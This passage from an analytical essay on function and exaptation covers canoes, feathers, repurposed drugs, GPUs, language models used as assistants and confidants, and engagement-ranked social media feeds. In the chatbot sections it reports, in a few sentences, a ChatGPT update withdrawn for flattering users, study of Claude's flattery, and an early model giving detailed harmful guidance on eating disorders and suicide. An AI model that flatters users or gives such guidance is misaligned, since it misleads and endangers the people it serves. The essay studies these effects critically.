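A student in one of these chains might inherit a fast arrangement and keep three of the four weights where they were. She intends the wheel to be fast, but she may not know that the position of the bottom weight helps, in which case she has no intention about that weight in particular.

An intentionalist could reply that she has a blanket intention to keep whatever makes the wheel fast. That is a reasonable description of her, and of many violin makers. But the blanket intention covers useful and useless features alike, so it cannot distinguish them. To find out which features it gives a function to, we have to find out which ones make wheels fast.

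The reply also fails for effects that nobody wanted from the whole. Suppose a baker cares only about making nourishing bread. One of his recipes happens to fill the street with a pleasant smell, passers-by come in without knowing what drew them, and he keeps baking that loaf because it sells. His wish for nourishing bread does not cover the smell, and even a wish to sell bread would cover it only as part of "whatever works". On a selection theory, the smell is for bringing in customers simply because that effect is why he still uses the recipe.

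Not every feature that survives has a selected function. Suppose every canoe in a harbour has a notch in the stern. The notch has a selected function if canoes without it used to lose their steering oars, so builders had fewer of them to copy. It has none if the first builder's tool slipped and everyone has copied the mark ever since, because notched canoes never competed with canoes without a notch. It also has none if notched canoes won out only because the same builder made better hulls, since there was then selection of notches but not selection for them. If the notch once held an oar that nobody uses any more, it has lost its function on a theory that bases function on recent history.

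### Telling a function from a leftover

Filling in the notch and checking whether the canoe gets worse would show what the notch does now, and so whether it has a system function, but not why builders kept it. A negative result can also mislead, because the notch might matter only in a rare storm. Similarly, skipping the last stage of cassava processing might do no visible harm for years. Engineers studying Roman concrete face the same difficulty, as do researchers studying parts of neural networks whose contribution is unclear.

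When a practice is interrupted by accident, the results can show what it does. A reader of Mercier and Morin's post cited the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. After a terrible harvest, farmers had sold all their processed cassava at high prices, come home hungry and eaten the roots straight from the field. Until then, nobody there had heard of anyone being poisoned. Mercier replied that this was a different population and that the symptoms sounded acute, so we can learn little from the outbreak about the slow poisoning that resting the cassava prevents.

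As with the red kettle that boils quickly, evidence about history has to come from cases where the features occurred separately, such as old canoes with a good hull and no notch. But failures rarely survive. Even the 470 violins are ones that owners thought worth keeping, so they may not represent everything the workshops made.

If people keep a feature because of an effect, they should become careless about it once the effect stops mattering. Rogers and Ehrlich report that canoe-building knowledge in Oceania is eroding quickly now that survival no longer depends on it. But some practices outlast their usefulness. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* discusses Boyd's suggestion that a social norm may persist because people punish those who break it. It also sets out a test of whether people adopt practices because they can see that they work. If they do, their ancestors' practices should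 have little influence unless they are still the best option. So if two neighbouring villages have the same waves and timber but each still builds its grandparents' canoe, at least some of the differences between the canoes are probably left over from the past.

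## Exaptation, or how existing features and capabilities acquire new functions

Features left over from the past sometimes turn out to be useful for something new. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba thought biology needed a word for this. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, pointed out that some biologists called a trait an "adaptation" because natural selection had built it for what it now does, while others meant only that it is useful now. They proposed two words:

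- **Adaptation:** a useful feature that selection built for its current role.
- **Exaptation:** a useful feature that evolved for another role, or for no role at all, and only later took on its current one.

Darwin had already described a case in the skulls of young mammals. The bones have not yet fused at birth, and the gaps between them help the animal through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles have the same gaps, and they only have to get out of an egg. Darwin inferred that the gaps came from the way skulls grow and that mammals later took advantage of them in giving birth.

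### Feathers, herons and hyenas

Gould and Vrba's main example is the feather. In a scenario they took from other palaeontologists and did not vouch for, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm. Larger feathers then developed on the arms because they helped catch insects, and these later proved useful for flight. Gould and Vrba wrote that a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that early feathers were exaptations for flight. Palaeontologists have since found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly, mostly in China. Xu and Barrett (2025), in *The origin and early evolution of feathers*, conclude that feathers came before both birds and flight, and that the earliest known ones were simple filaments, probably for insulation, camouflage or display.

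A useful feature can also begin as a by-product. Female spotted hyenas have genitals that look almost exactly like a male's, and members of a clan inspect each other's when they meet. The zoologist Hans Kruuk concluded that the female's must have evolved for this greeting, since he could think of no other purpose. Gould and Vrba suggested that they were a side effect of the high levels of male hormones that make the females large and dominant, and that the greeting came later. They admitted that the order might be the reverse, but complained that biologists had overlooked the by-product explanation because they assumed that a feature's current use explains its origin. It would be easy to make the same mistake about a chatbot's flattery, which may have begun as a by-product even if it now brings users back.

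A co-opted feature is unlikely to be perfect for its new role, so selection usually goes on to refine it. Gould and Vrba called these refinements secondary adaptations. The basic design of a bird's feathers, for example, is an exaptation for flight, but many later changes to the wing are adaptations for flight. Some new uses change a feature less. The black heron of Africa spreads its wings over shallow water to make a patch of shade in which it can see fish. The posture seems to have evolved for fishing, but the wings look no different from those of related species that do not fish this way.

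This mixing has made the word unpopular with biologists. Larson, Stephens and colleagues, in *Exapting Exaptation*, note that almost every trait developed from an earlier version that did something else, so all adaptations could count as exaptations. They suggest keeping the word for cases where someone deliberately gives a thing a new function. That would make it easier to apply, but it would exclude any feature that acquires a new role without anyone intending it. The broader definition can still be informative in cases like the black heron's wing, because flight explains the wing's shape and fishing does not.

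### When a new use becomes a function

Gould and Vrba reserved "function" for adaptations and said exaptations have only "effects". A theory that bases function on recent selection can also assign functions to exaptations. Eaton calls the Basset Hound's long ears an exaptation because breeders once kept them for trapping scent and now keep them for cuteness. She counts cuteness as a proper function even though the ears have not changed.

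In *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics*, Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo (2020) distinguish two kinds of function. A trait's *origin function* is an effect that selection shaped it to have. Its *maintenance function* is an effect that selection now maintains by weeding out variants without it, whether or not selection ever shaped the trait for that effect. Trapping scent is an origin function of the hound's ears, and looking cute is a maintenance function.

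A maintenance function can even arise without any improvement. Linquist and colleagues describe a stretch of RNA in a mould that, in some strains, can cut itself out of a longer strand unaided. In other strains, a protein happened to stick to the RNA and steady it. Mutations that would otherwise have ruined the RNA then did no harm, and they accumulated until the RNA could no longer work without the protein. Selection now preserves the attachment, though the attachment never made anything work better. Similarly, a town might let its footbridge rot because people can walk along the top of an aqueduct. The town then needs the aqueduct as a bridge, though nobody has made it any better for walking on.

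### New uses for old technology

The term "exaptation" has been more successful in the study of technology, where people often know a thing's original purpose. Larson and colleagues mention the Trinidadian steel drum, which carnival performers made from oil containers, and French farmers who turned the hubs of old cartwheels into revolving stiles. In 1945 Percy Spencer, an engineer at Raytheon, noticed that a magnetron, a radar part that generates microwaves, had melted a candy bar in his pocket. Raytheon modified the magnetron for cooking and introduced a microwave oven two years later.

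*Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving* (Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio, 2017) made the first attempt to count exaptations across an industry, by studying new uses of drugs. It defines exaptation by whether there is demand for the new use, regardless of whether the product is redesigned, and illustrates this with a cake pan used as a flying toy. If a designer only imagines throwing a pan, that is not yet exaptation. If children throw pans around, the case is uncertain. If a shop sells ordinary cake pans at a profit as flying discs, that counts, because a new market exists even though the pan is unchanged. A frisbee on sale also counts, but a redesigned pan that nobody sells does not.

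Drugs suit such a study because the US Food and Drug Administration approves each one for stated uses, and doctors may then prescribe it for others. Andriani and colleagues used a commercial database to list the new uses that had emerged by 2013 for 83 drugs approved between 1998 and 2000. They left out any uses that the database classed as ineffective. The drugs entered the market with 151 uses in total and gained another 430.

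Many new uses were close to the old ones, so Andriani and colleagues needed a way to identify the real departures. They first used a standard classification of diseases with 17 broad classes and their subclasses. They counted a new use if it fell in a different class or subclass from the original. They excluded 26 uses that researchers had written about before the drug went on sale. But the classification can mislead. For example, a drug that eases pain in cancer patients may look like a cancer drug. Two coders therefore examined every pair of uses, including how the drug worked in each, and rejected 62 that the classification had counted.

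By the coders' stricter method, 179 of the 430 new uses (42%) were exaptations. The average was about 2.2 per drug, but 46 drugs had none and thalidomide had 45, a quarter of the total. Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and was withdrawn after it caused severe birth defects. In 1964 a doctor gave it to a patient with a painful complication of leprosy, hoping only to sedate him, and the complication cleared up.

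None of these uses required a change to the drug. If a new function always required a redesign, none of the 179 would count as a function. That seems wrong for thalidomide, a sedative that was withdrawn and later used to treat complications of leprosy and then a blood cancer. However, the study does not show that all 179 are selected functions, because a use can appear in the database without producing enough sales to affect whether the company keeps making the drug. The 42% is therefore better evidence of how often people co-opt drugs than of how often drugs acquire new functions. The figure may also be higher than it would be in other industries, because a drug encounters thousands of chemical processes in the body and so probably has more unplanned effects than a hammer. Andriani and colleagues could only speculate about other industries.

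### Graphics processors

Artificial intelligence runs on co-opted hardware. Graphics processors, or GPUs, were originally designed to draw images, mainly for video games. A game has to calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, so the chip performs the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training a neural network also consists largely of multiplications and additions that a chip can do at once, though the designers of early graphics chips were not thinking of neural networks.

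In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation without expressing their problems as graphics operations. Five years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two gaming cards and won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Other researchers soon began using graphics chips for neural networks too. In 2017 Nvidia began adding circuits called tensor cores to speed up the matrix multiplication that neural networks depend on, and many of its data-centre processors now have no display output.

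The chips on the two cards in Toronto resembled the heron's wing, because their new use had little or no influence on their design. Later chips are more like a modern bird's wing, since their parallel arithmetic comes from graphics and their tensor cores are secondary adaptations. By any of the main theories, training neural networks is now a proper function of a data-centre GPU. Theorists could disagree about whether it was a proper function of the chips Nvidia made between 2012 and 2017, when some customers were already buying them for neural networks but the company had made fewer changes for that purpose.

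### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, propose a test for whether something has acquired a new function, which is whether its development changed along with its use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started to play with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy, added colours and made moulds for it. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it became a toy because of this change in both use and development.

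Grzankowski and colleagues contrast this with WD-40 (short for "water displacement"), a spray designed to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it to lubricate hinges or remove rust, but they see little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it better at either. They conclude that it is still "just a water displacer", however often people use it for something else.

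This rules out what Eaton calls conventionalism, the view that an artifact's function is simply what people regularly use it for. Eaton uses one of her forks only to scrape burnt pans, but it is still a fork. A conventionalist might reply that functions belong to kinds of things rather than single forks. Eaton answers that the same problem arises for kinds, because holding papers is a rare use even for paper clips in general. Conventionalism also has difficulty explaining the function of an item that left the factory broken, because nobody has ever used it successfully for anything.

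Under some theories, use can still confer a weaker kind of function. Under Cummins's definition, WD-40 has the system function of lubricating when it helps a gate swing. The simplest intentionalism goes further and counts lubricating as a function of the can for anyone who keeps it for that purpose. Neither theory requires the product to change, but neither implies that a can that lubricates badly is defective by the standard of the product as a whole.

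The WD-40 example is also weaker than it looks. On its website, the company says it is a myth that WD-40 is not really a lubricant, and describes the product as "a unique, special blend of lubricants". A company has reason to advertise as many uses as it can. But if it intends customers to lubricate things with the spray, lubricating is an intended function, whatever the original designers had in mind.

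On a selection theory, the unchanged formula doesn't settle whether lubricating is a function of the spray. The company may have kept the formula for reasons unrelated to lubrication, or partly because it already lubricates well enough and customers would reject a version that didn't. In the second case, lubricating is a maintenance function. To find out, we would need to know what happened when the company considered other formulas, or whether it would still make the spray if people bought it only to displace water.

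Eaton mentions the round dashboard socket that carmakers originally installed for a cigarette lighter. Drivers now use it mostly to power portable devices, and the lighter is typically an optional extra. If carmakers keep fitting the socket because drivers want power, then supplying power is its selected function, even if its shape still suits a lighter better than a phone charger. The same is true of the shop's unmodified cake pans once the factory makes more of them to sell as flying discs. Refinement is good evidence that a new use has become a function, but I don't think it is required.

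### Text predictors as assistants

Grzankowski and colleagues developed their test to answer the claim that a language model is "just a next-token predictor", a token being a word or fragment of a word. They first ask why nobody settles for an even simpler description, that a model only crunches numbers. They answer that pretraining adjusts the numbers to make the model better at predicting the next token, so the purpose of the arithmetic is prediction. But developers then train the model further to answer questions, give advice or write medical reports. If being optimised for prediction makes a number cruncher into a predictor, then being optimised for answering questions should make the model more than a predictor.

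This argument requires only that refining something for a new use is enough to give it a new function, so it does not depend on the WD-40 example. Intentionalists can accept that here because the developers mean the model to answer questions, and selection theorists can accept it because the training favours responses that do so. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but that describes how it works, as "it burns petrol" does for a car, and does not settle what the model is for.

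Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that the simpler description explains too little. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Describing both as token predictors does not explain why the baseball model can list pitchers from the 1970s but cannot say how to whisk an egg. I find this argument less persuasive. A defender of the simpler description can say that one model learned to predict text about baseball and the other text about baking, which explains the difference well enough. The models' history of further training is a better reason to say they have different functions.

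The first assistants seem to fit the Play-Doh pattern. A base model will often answer a question if someone gives it the beginning of a written interview to continue, so people could use a text predictor as a rough assistant before anyone had refined it for that role. Developers soon began refining these models, and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that OpenAI describes are now routine.

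Prediction may never have been the model's original purpose. Developers presumably paid for pretraining so that a network could acquire more general abilities by practising prediction, much as a pianist practises scales in order to play music. On an intentionalist theory, a base model may therefore have been for useful language tasks from the start, and later training only made it better at them. On a selection theory, it is easier to call its use for those tasks exaptation, because pretraining favoured only accurate prediction.

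### Chatbots as confidants

People have also used general language models as friends and counsellors. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI let other companies build products on its model, including Replika, an app in which users create an artificial friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that many users fell in love with these companions and that some said they needed them to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI had not trained its model for therapy. When Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicide, it sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance.

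OpenAI did not respond by refining the model as a companion. The two companies parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. The Replika app was designed for companionship, but OpenAI's general model served that purpose only inside the app, as an old dinner plate might serve as a saucer under a flowerpot. If Replika adapted its own copy of the model for friendly conversation, that copy would pass the Play-Doh test, but the general model would not.

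ChatGPT later acquired the same use on a much larger scale. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, written with the MIT Media Lab, stated that ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships", though people might use it that way. An automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions found no signs of empathy, affection or support in the great majority of conversations. Even among heavy users of the voice feature, only a small group often had emotional conversations, and its members were more likely than other heavy users to consider ChatGPT a friend.

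Six weeks later, after withdrawing the update that flattered users, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. It admitted that this use "wasn't a primary focus" at the time and promised to treat it with great care. The two statements are compatible, because a person can ask whether to leave a marriage without showing affection for the chatbot. A rare use can also still involve many people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

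Some of the refinement came before OpenAI's admission. Over several years, a team at the company had changed ChatGPT's voice from a prudent robot's to a warm, empathetic friend's. This presumably made it a more attractive confidant, whether or not the team had that use in mind. GPT-5, which followed in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI said an October update made the model better at recognising distress and calming the conversation. The company also added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents whose children planned to harm themselves.

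Not all of these changes give a product a new function. If tenants sunbathe on a flat roof and the landlord puts up a railing, he has made the roof safer but not necessarily turned it into a terrace. The reminders and alerts likewise make the product safer without necessarily giving it a new function. Better handling of distress goes further, because it improves the advice itself. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory helped compare GPT-5 with the model it replaced, said that the new model tailored its recommendations to a user's symptoms but missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. By late 2025, then, giving personal advice seems to pass the Play-Doh test.

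Companionship is a harder case because some of OpenAI's refinements worked against it and others supported it. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems, and OpenAI let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, including a "friendly" one. Since this option came after those complaints, it was probably in part a refinement for people who used ChatGPT as a friend, though a choice of tone is also useful to people who only want help with a spreadsheet.

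People use other general assistants in the same way. By 2026, Anthropic was studying how often Claude flattered people who asked for personal guidance. Such measurements can guide refinement, but they do not change the model by themselves. Meta's chat characters, however, are not exaptations at the product level, because their developers intended them for social conversation from the beginning.

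## Recommender systems that select for engagement

Well before ChatGPT, companies chose between versions of their software by watching how users reacted. Many of the best-documented examples are recommender systems, which pick the posts or videos each person sees on a social media site. Most favour items that the person is likely to click on, reply to or keep watching, behaviour that companies call engagement.

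*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains why platforms rely on predicted engagement. They sell users' attention to advertisers, so they want to keep people entertained, but that goal is too vague for software to use when choosing between two posts. Software can instead calculate how likely someone is to click on each one. On X, formerly Twitter, people write about 400 million posts a day and each person reads only a few hundred, so the software has to leave out nearly everything.

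### How a feed ranks posts

X (2026) has published the code for its main feed with a description of how it works. Each time someone opens the feed, the software goes through these steps:

1. It collects recent posts from accounts the person follows and searches for others that might interest them.
2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.
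3. A neural network uses the person's past likes, replies and shares to estimate how likely they are to like each remaining post, reply to it, linger on it, block its author and so on.
4. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.
5. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, makes a few other adjustments, and shows the posts with the highest scores.

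The main calculation is therefore:

*score* = Σ *weight* × Pr(*action*)

The weights can change which post appears first. In the version Twitter published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* that replies could count 27 times as much as likes, which makes the weight of a like 0.5. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5, or 0.235. A political jibe with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.295, so it appears above the photo.

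According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply to 5. If a like still counts for 0.5, the photo now scores 0.15 and the jibe 0.125, so the photo appears first without anyone at X having to know what either post is about.

Engineers choose between ranking rules by running A/B tests that compare how long people stay and how many come back. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) reports that in Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a feed that put the newest posts first.

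### Posts, styles and rules

Selection acts differently on individual posts, their creators' styles and the ranking rules.

For posts, ranking is mostly sorting, like shaking Sober's toy until the small balls reach the bottom. It explains why a post is near the top of the feed, but not why the post exists. A new post gets its first ranking from a prediction, before it has affected anyone. That prediction depends on how people responded to earlier posts, so a new joke about airlines may rank highly because earlier ones drew replies. But only resharing makes more copies of the post itself.

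Video styles fit Millikan's definition of a direct function better. A video maker sees which of her videos did well and makes more like them, and her rivals imitate her. If people now make videos with loud openings partly because loud openings held viewers' attention better than quiet ones, the loudness has the selected function of holding attention. The maker may know that loud openings help, or she may copy everything about her most successful video without knowing what made it work.

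Ranking rules carry over from one version of the software to the next. If engineers keep a heavy weight on replies because it increased use of the site, increasing use is the weight's selected function, and also what the engineers intended it to do.

Selection of posts and selection of ranking rules can favour different things. A hostile post may rank highly because it attracts many replies, but a feed full of such posts may drive people away over several months. A week-long A/B test could miss this.

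### YouTube's move to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* admits that this rewarded videos with enticing thumbnails even if viewers soon stopped watching. The company switched to favouring videos that increased the total time people spent watching.

Suppose YouTube suggests each of two videos to 100 people. Thirty click on the one with a misleading thumbnail and watch for a minute each, or 30 minutes in total. Ten click on the other and watch for eight minutes each, or 80 minutes in total. The misleading video gets more clicks but less watch time.

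YouTube said it made the change because it took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and because it wanted to compete with television and earn more money for video creators. Watch time was therefore partly a measure of satisfaction and partly a goal in itself.

YouTube reported that total viewing time rose immediately. When it later applied the same principle to search results, it summed up its tests as "less clicking, more watching." Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that people were watching each video for longer, an average of 3.95 minutes compared with 3.39 that January, but that total time on the site had fallen along with the number of views. This conflicts with YouTube's account. The company later told Business Insider, for *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*,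 that watch time had since grown by 50% a year. If that figure is right, any fall did not last.

Some video makers tried to adapt by making their videos shorter so that viewers would finish them, and others by making them longer to fill more time. YouTube told both groups that they had misunderstood, because it was rewarding videos for their contribution to a whole viewing session. If neither tactic worked, neither had a selected function, although both had intended functions.

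Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube said ranking by watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. The article gave no measurement of this effect, but YouTube was by then working on a new metric, "quality watch time".

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank these higher. He warned that publishers would reach fewer people, and he promised to keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting.

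Zuckerberg said that research had found passive viewing to be worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites internal documents that reveal another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

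Facebook measured success with a points system. A like was worth one point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five. A significant comment was worth 30, with adjustments for how well the people involved knew each other. Apart from those adjustments, the system Hagey and Horwitz describe gave no more credit for consoling a friend than for insulting a stranger's opinion.

The change was a success by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day, while time on the site fell as expected. But many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that divisive posts were doing best, and cited a BuzzFeed list about white people that drew 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

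Political parties changed their style. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly but that "you use what works." The parties come close to describing selection, but they have a reason to blame Facebook for their own negativity. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months. Those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, so this independent figure doesn't settle whether the ranking was responsible.

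Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to a term in the ranking formula that promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In spring 2020, Facebook removed the term for health and civic topics, which reduced the spread of false posts. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it caused a material loss of interactions. We therefore know what the alternative was and why Facebook rejected it, whereas we may never know this for the medieval fork. According to a theory that bases function on recent selection, the term's function where Facebook kept it was to increase interactions.

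### The audit of Twitter

Twitter users may see angry posts because the platform's ranking promotes such posts or because they chose to follow people who write them. Milli and colleagues designed their audit to separate these two causes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

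The tweets that Twitter ranked highly expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, or towards the reader's own side when an opponent had written them. The difference was a modest 0.24 standard deviations. The difference in anger was larger, at 0.47 overall and 0.75 for political tweets. Readers also felt worse about their opponents after reading these tweets.

Twitter's ranking kept people on the site longer, and participants liked its selection slightly better overall than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted to see its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations.

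Ranking by stated preference would also have disadvantages. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by how much they said they wanted them, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the reader's political opponents disappeared. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The audit captured a single moment, so it could not measure how Twitter's ranking had already influenced what people wrote or whom they followed.

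Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap on X in autumn 2024. Among 715 users, the posts available from accounts they followed tended to match their stated values (a correlation of 0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted tended to conflict with them (−0.15). People's likes and reposts fitted their values much better than their replies did, perhaps because people often reply to argue. If so, a ranking that weights replies heavily would show people more posts to argue with, which could explain the gap. The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those actions were replies.

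### Whether hostility itself draws people in

These findings show that engagement ranking favoured hostile posts, but not that it favoured them because they were hostile. Hostility might only accompany something else that increases engagement, such as political content. Re-ranking experiments can help separate these explanations.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X users during the 2024 US election campaign. For a week, a browser extension pushed posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules far down some users' feeds, which cut their exposure to these posts by 91%. These users ended up about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. Their likes, reposts and visits did not fall significantly. Political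 posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

This suggests that there may have been selection for political content but only selection of hostility. But the study had only 1,256 participants, and most of the small differences in engagement were in the direction critics of the platforms would expect. A company that tests a rule on millions of people can detect and act on an effect too small to show up in a study of this size. An earlier field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others did find that toxic content increased engagement.

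*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the same election, 9,386 people saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that supporters of both parties might value, and one added news from reliable sources. On average, people with the new feeds spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Hostility between party supporters fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, and people reported slightly worse experiences.

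The result for X shows that a feed can be less divisive without users spending less time on it. We can't tell from this result whether hostility had helped hold their attention, because the alternative feeds added attractive material as well as moving or removing other posts.

### Small effects on political attitudes

Other experiments found little or no change in people's feelings about politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 4,965 X users spent about seven weeks with either the ranked feed or the chronological one. People who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several current issues, but their party loyalty and their feelings about the other party did not change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on attitudes, perhaps because people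 kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that greatly reduced how much people saw from politically sympathetic sources. They saw less incivility and misinformation as a result, but such sources did not appear to polarise them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports that more extreme recommendations on an imitation of YouTube changed what people watched and for how long but barely changed their opinions.

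These results weaken the claim that feeds have divided whole societies. They matter less for identifying a ranking rule's function, because a company can keep the rule for its effect on viewing time whether or not it changes anyone's mind. The experiments also changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most, so parties and publishers had no reason to adapt their style in response.

### Impulsive users and a well-meaning company

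Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, prove that a gap between what people watch and what they say they want can arise even if a company wants only to make its users happy. Greed is therefore an obvious explanation for the gap, but not the only one. They compare the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

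In their model, each user has a deliberate side and an impulsive side. Four quantities describe a visit:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the user still wants to be there.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could be doing.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item sets off an impulse to see the next one, whether or not she wants to stay.

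The user first sees the items she wants, then remains until her impulses let her stop. The expected length of the visit and its net benefit to her are:

*length* = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

*benefit* = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, her deliberate side foresees this and she doesn't visit. Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. If *q* is 0.8, she wants five items on average.

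| Feed | Items she wants | *p* | Items she sees | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More interesting | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| More tempting | 5 | 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very tempting | 5 | 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Too tempting | 5 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The more interesting feed is twice as good for the user as the more tempting one, but both produce visits of six items, so a company that sees only visit length can't tell them apart. If the company used an A/B test, it would choose the very tempting feed over both. If it keeps making feeds more tempting, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits.

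In this example, temptation has the selected function of prolonging visits, though the company never intended to tempt anyone. The model doesn't establish how common this is. It assumes that the deliberate side's wishes are the user's real ones and that she can predict how much a visit will benefit her. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that some content is both more tempting and more valuable, in which case longer visits can mean that users are better off. The Twitter audit fits the model, but people may also overstate in surveys how civil they want politics to be.

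### Whether the companies got what they intended

A sceptic could say that nothing here diverges from the companies' intentions, and for the rules themselves this is largely right. YouTube wanted people to watch more and Facebook wanted them to comment more, and both companies chose rules that had these effects. Intentionalist and selection theories both imply that the 30 points for a comment were there to encourage comments.

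But intending to raise a metric is not the same as intending every trait that raises it, or every effect of those traits. The public record supports the following classification of what the companies intended or foresaw when they made the changes:

| Change | Effect | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2012 | Longer viewing, less clickbait | Intended |
| YouTube, 2012 | Video makers altering the length of their videos | No sign that YouTube intended or foresaw it |
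| YouTube, 2012 | Success for outlandish videos, according to critics | No sign that YouTube intended or foresaw it |
| Facebook, 2018 | More comments and conversation | Intended |
| Facebook, 2018 | Less time on the site, less reach for publishers | Foreseen |
| Facebook, 2018 | Posts that beg for comments | Foreseen, and Facebook tried to prevent it |
| Facebook, 2018 | Parties attacking each other more | No sign that Facebook intended or foresaw it |

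For Twitter, the audit measured what the ranking did, and cannot tell us what its engineers expected.

An effect can also become an intended function later. Facebook's researchers had reported the parties' complaints by April 2019, so the company knew about the hostility when Zuckerberg declined, a year later, to give up interactions for a calmer feed. He may have accepted the hostility as an unwanted side effect, much as Microsoft accepted the defects in Windows 95. If he had kept the rule because he thought angry posts were producing the comments, he would have been more like Artiga's gardener, and producing comments would have become an intended function of the anger. The memos that Hagey and Horwitz quote show that he cared about the number of interactions, but not that he thought anger was producing them.

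On a selection theory, the rule's function doesn't depend on his beliefs. If the rule stayed in place partly because it promoted angry posts and these brought in comments, promoting them was one of its functions, even if he sincerely regretted it. The experiments don't show whether angry posts brought in more comments than calmer political ones would have.

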